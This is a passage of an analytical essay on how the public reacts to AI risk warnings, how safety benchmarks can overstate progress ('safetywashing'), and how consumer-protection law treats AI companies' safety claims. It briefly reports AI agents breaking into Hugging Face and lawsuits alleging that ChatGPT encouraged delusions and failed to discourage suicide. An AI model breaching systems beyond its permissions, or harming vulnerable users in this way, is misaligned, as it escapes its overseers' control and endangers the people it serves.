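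Focus groups from the summer of 2026 offer more direct evidence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to a script about AI risk. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei as a reason to fear catastrophe, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings of danger no longer struck them as fearmongering.

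An incident that outsiders can check and that embarrasses the company involved should persuade sceptics better than an executive's opinion. But Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for instance by acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. It was also looking for a message that would build support for regulation. The result is a good reason to run a proper experiment that uses a larger sample and changes only the source.

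### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics such as Sarah Shoker complain that the AI industry would rather talk about future catastrophes than present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk distracts the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second study.

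Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms.

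One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

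This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a survey respondent can rate every danger highly, while a legislature has time for only a few bills. The experiments also varied only the content of the headlines, all of which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so the results can't show how people would react to the same warning in an AI company's press release.

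Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues ran a message test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (October 2025), to find out which warnings would move Americans to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed them to 1,063 people, four at a time. People had to choose the most and least compelling of each four. Each person did this 15 times and so saw each message about three times on average.

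Messages about jobs did best, those about children did consistently well, and those about existential risk did worst overall. If extinction were crowding out other worries, messages about it should have done better. A respondent could believe every message and still find a threat to their children more moving, so the result doesn't mean that people thought extinction impossible. Like Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues varied the message's subject but not its source.

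### When people trust too much

Only 3% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they trusted AI leaders a lot, so few seem in danger of trusting them too much. But people can depend on a product without trusting its makers. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, is deeply concerned about what AI does to children but regularly uses it to create assignments. Her choice may be sensible, but cases like hers make a poll about executives a poor measure of how much people rely on AI companies' safeguards.

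People can also believe a warning too readily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how 89 people answered the same questions before and after a discussion of extinction risk at Harvard in March 2026. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The newcomers may have been right to change their estimates most, since they had the most to learn. But there was no comparison group, and someone hearing a strong case for the first time can't easily tell what a well-informed opponent would say.

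The public can trust safeguards too much because of "safetywashing", which means presenting something as progress on safety when it isn't. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", the same practice in environmental claims. A company can do this without lying, by publishing a real improvement on a test with "safety" in its name and letting readers assume that the test measures what they care about.

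In *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a general capability score, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely. For example, more capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. One exception was a benchmark that counts knowledge about making weapons as a danger. More capable models did worse on it because they had more of that knowledge.

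Suppose a company reports that its new model scores 80 on a truthfulness test, up from 65, and that a model of its general ability would be expected to score 78. The new model does make fewer false statements, which benefits its users. But 13 of the 15 points came with the extra capability, and a company with no interest in safety would have gained them too. People therefore can't tell from the score whether the developer is sincere or strategic. A model that became more capable and less willing to help with weapons would be better evidence, because greater capability doesn't by itself make a model less willing to help.

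*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare results. Without such tests, readers can't tell whether a small improvement is real or luck. This criticism applies equally to claims about capability and safety, but customers soon notice if a model can't write code, while a weak safeguard may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt.

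### Safety claims as promises to consumers

Courts can punish a company for inviting too much trust. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

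American consumer-protection law generally forbids claims that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal version, doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. An executive who sincerely believed that a chatbot was safe for teenagers could therefore still have broken the law by saying so.

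These lawsuits are mainly about whether the safeguards worked as advertised. If the states won, that would be evidence that OpenAI had overstated ChatGPT's safety, but not much evidence about whether the company's leaders believe their warnings about extinction.

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2023 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether OpenAI had harmed consumers through unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 the commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they tested chatbots that act as companions and what they told parents about the risks. The order was for a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

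In two smaller cases, regulators acted against specific claims. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools, of exaggerating their ability to detect weapons. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. The settlement allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. The same year, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state thought was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

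Both companies had made claims that investigators could check. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is much harder to disprove, and courts often treat such vague praise as ordinary sales talk. The claims that are most informative to customers therefore also carry the most legal risk.

### More honest claims or fewer claims

Liability can make a claim more credible if a careless company can expect to pay more than a careful one. Suppose a company gains 6 by advertising that its chatbot protects children. If its safeguards are good, there is a 10% chance that a court will later find the claim deceptive, because safeguards sometimes fail and courts make mistakes. If its safeguards are weak, the chance is 50%.

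| Penalty | Gain with good safeguards | Gain with weak safeguards | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | Both |
| 20 | 4 | −4 | Only the company with good safeguards |
| 80 | −2 | −34 | Neither |

With these numbers, customers can rely on the claim only if the penalty is more than 12 and no more than 60. If courts mistakenly found against the careful company 30% of the time, the upper limit would fall from 60 to 20, and a penalty that had worked before might stop every company from making the claim.

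In theory, customers should also learn from silence. If companies with good safeguards advertise them, a company that says nothing probably has something to hide. People draw that conclusion less readily than they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which one player saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player guessed the number, and the first wanted a high guess. Players with low numbers tended to stay silent, and the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. A company with weak safeguards might therefore lose less by saying nothing than theory predicts.

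Something similar may have happened with climate promises. In a 2022 survey of more than 1,200 companies by the consultancy South Pole, nearly a quarter of those with science-based climate targets didn't plan to publicise them. Fear of greenwashing accusations is one plausible reason, though the survey doesn't show how much the law contributed to their silence.

Governments can limit companies' silence by requiring them to publish certain information and punishing them if it is false. California's SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their safety procedures, also bans them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects a careful company that turns out to be wrong.

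The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. A company with weak safeguards could easily decide that a reassuring statement was worth the risk, unless it expected many violations or feared the publicity more than the fine.
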